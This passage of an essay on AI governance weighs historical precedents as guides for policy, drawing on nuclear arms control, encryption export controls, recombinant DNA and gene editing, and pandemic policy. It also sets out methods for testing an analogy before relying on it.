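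Covid-19 killed millions of people, and its origin remains in dispute. The US government did not publish a major new policy on risky pathogen research until May 2024, and gave institutions a year to prepare. The day before it was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to replace it and to suspend federal funding for dangerous pathogen research in the meantime. The pandemic agreement that World Health Organization members adopted in May 2025 does not let the organisation order changes to any country's laboratories.

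The size of a disaster seems to matter less for reform than one might expect. In 2014 officials knew what had gone wrong in the anthrax laboratory. After Covid-19, people who suspected a laboratory leak wanted different reforms from those who thought the virus had come from animals. The case for stricter laboratory rules did not really depend on who was right, since SARS had already escaped from a Beijing laboratory in 2004. But the dispute made it easy to treat support for those rules as taking sides.

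This is only one comparison, and it also helped the 2014 pause that scientists had been arguing about bird flu experiments for several years, so a possible remedy was already under discussion.

DeLeo and colleagues argue that Covid-19 does not fit the usual definition of a focusing event because experts had expected a pandemic, and the outbreak developed over weeks and affected the whole world. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* treats it as a prime example, marked by misinformation and political polarisation. Both descriptions give reason to doubt that an AI-assisted pandemic would lead to a clear set of AI reforms.

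### How scholars use the nuclear analogy

Some research on AI precedents looks at failures. The best evidence comes from Hatz, who reviewed 43 English-language works that combined nuclear history with AI governance. Hatz found them by searching academic databases and the web, then checking reference lists. Each work had to focus mainly on AI, engage properly with a nuclear case or theory, and make recommendations. These rules make sense for a review of lessons, but they could exclude an author who studied nuclear history and concluded that it offered no useful advice.

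Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas.

| Problem area | What the works study | Main lessons for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early development of the technology | Attempts at secrecy and international control in the 1930s and 1940s | Mostly warnings, plus evidence that a crisis can make radical ideas respectable |
| International security and strategy | Arms races, deterrence and non-proliferation | Ways to keep rivalry stable and control important inputs |
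| International institutions and agreements | The IAEA and arms control treaties | Combine parts of several institutions and find something that inspectors can verify |
| Domestic safety regulation | Nuclear power regulators, liability law and incident reporting | Adapt methods that already work |

Hatz values the analogy for its concepts, warnings and bolder options, and the review gives examples of these. One borrowed concept is "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival powers deter each other from seeking dominance through AI because each could sabotage the other's systems. Another work combines nuclear arms races with patent races, and finds that investing in safety can increase overall risk if it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner.

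The philosopher Toby Ord notes that Soviet spies obtained key secrets from the Manhattan Project despite very tight security. He concludes that a laboratory cannot safely leave its safety work until just before it builds powerful AI, because rivals would be close behind. Some authors suggest a bolder option, international control of computing power, much like the control that the 1946 plans proposed for nuclear work.

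Choosing precedents by their outcome is less of a problem when a proposal borrows a concept than when it draws a lesson or a warning. A concept such as deterrence can be helpful whether or not it worked. But a warning based on one failure has much the same weakness as a lesson based on one success. Soviet spying shows that strong security can fail, but not how often. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge this problem, since there has been only one nuclear age to study.

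### How often failures are studied

By Hatz's account, at least seven of the 43 works examine something that failed or only partly worked. Their subjects include Soviet spying, the physicist Leo Szilard's efforts to keep fission research secret, the Baruch Plan, gaps in arms control verification, and failed cooperation on nuclear safety. The number may well be higher, because a review can't mention everything each work covers.

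Works on early nuclear history and international control often discuss failures, while Hatz describes the works on domestic safety regulation as quite optimistic. Proposals for an accident board or a regulator like those for drugs belong to the second group, so they may have the most to gain from studying failures.

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND report, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose these cases mainly because influential people were already citing them, and because they differ from one another. These criteria do not select directly for success, and two of the four cases include clear failures.

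From the 1970s the US government restricted exports of strong encryption, which it treated as a munition. Determined users obtained it anyway, and American software companies lost sales to foreign competitors. The rules also encouraged weak "export-grade" versions, which caused security problems long after the government had mostly dropped the controls. Vermeer concludes that policymakers should be wary of any AI rule that depends heavily on controlling the spread of software or model weights.

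Genetic engineering is a rarer kind of precedent because it includes both a success and a failure. In the 1970s scientists voluntarily paused certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. About 140 people met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 and agreed on how to resume them safely. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies, despite Chinese regulations and earlier public warnings. Other researchers had known about the work but not stopped it.

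Vermeer attributes the difference partly to the fact that the first group of researchers was small and discussed mainly technical safety, whereas gene editing of embryos involved more people, more money and harder ethical questions. AI looks more like gene editing. Vermeer notes that developers promptly ignored a 2023 call to pause AI development, even though many of them had signed it.

Vermeer's report defines a governance failure as a bad outcome that results from a breach of existing controls. This leaves a gap because the definition hardly covers leaded petrol, which for decades was subject to few controls.

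Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, also at RAND, compare the failed Baruch Plan with the later, more successful Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to Hatz, they conclude that rivals will reject a plan that appears to lock in one country's lead. Anyone proposing a US-led AI body should take that conclusion seriously. Comparing a failure with a success is more informative than studying either alone, though these two differ in too many ways to isolate a single cause.

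*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) praises seat belts, building codes and pesticide regulation, and draws lessons about acting early and being open from consumer products and climate policy. AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, a course reading, covers nuclear arms control, environmental agreements and armies' adoption of electricity. McNamara's *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* says the debate over arms control analogies is sometimes "overly selective".

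Studying only failures would be no better. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a test of automated policy analysis, links recent AI incidents to older events in seven kinds of chain, each ending in a catastrophe. These chains are useful for spotting familiar problems such as weak enforcement, but because they were chosen for their bad endings, they cannot show whether weak enforcement is also common where no catastrophe followed. RAND (2025) describes a workshop that instead asked participants to imagine a good future with AI and use history to work out how people might reach it. This is a reasonable way to generate ideas, but they would still need to be tested against cases that went badly.

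### Testing an analogy before using it

AI has been compared to fire, the human brain and first contact with aliens, examples Hatz cites from a 2023 review of AI metaphors by the researcher Matthijs Maas. Klyman and Piliero mention a list of 55 analogies from researchers at the University of Cambridge. With so many available, advocates can easily find one that supports what they already want.

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May taught the uses of history to officials at Harvard. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), they suggest that before using an analogy, officials should write down what they know about the present situation, what is unclear and what they are presuming. Officials should then list how the past case resembles the present one and how it differs.

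The swine flu scare of 1976 is one example. A soldier died at Fort Dix, New Jersey, from a virus that seemed related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million people got the vaccine before officials suspended the programme that December, after reports that some recipients had developed a rare form of paralysis. The pandemic never came. A list of differences between 1976 and 1918 would have included the fact that the virus had not been found spreading beyond the base.

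Klyman and Piliero list ten similarities and ten differences between AI and nuclear weapons. The hard part is deciding which ones matter. That developers often publish AI models openly matters a great deal for an inspectorate, while the fact that AI can resemble human intelligence matters very little. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) makes the related argument that cataloguing how AI differs from older technologies does not produce a workable way to govern it.

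The method works better when the lists are about a particular mechanism. Encryption software and open-weight models, for example, are both easy to copy, have large commercial markets, and can be supplied by foreign developers. But a small team can write encryption software on ordinary computers, whereas training a frontier model takes an enormous data centre. The encryption precedent is therefore strong evidence against trying to control a model after its release, but much weaker evidence against controls on training one.

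The political scientists David Dolowitz and David Marsh offer a complementary check. In *Learning from Abroad* (2000), they describe three ways in which a government can fail when it copies a policy from elsewhere:

- Uninformed transfer: the borrower does not know enough about how the original works.
- Incomplete transfer: the borrower leaves out parts that made the original succeed.
- Inappropriate transfer: the borrower ignores differences in the two countries' circumstances or aims.

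A proposal that expects an NTSB for AI to force companies to change would be uninformed, because the NTSB can only make recommendations. England's medical reporting system was incomplete, because it collected reports as aviation does but did not investigate enough. The cyber board was also incomplete, because it lacked the NTSB's independence and full-time staff. It was perhaps inappropriate as well, because it studied deliberate attacks rather than accidents.

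Sorting the problems this way shows which ones a better design can solve. Legislators can read more about the original institution and add staff, money or legal powers that an earlier copy lacked. They have far less control over whether foreign developers publish their models or whether a rival government wants to cheat.
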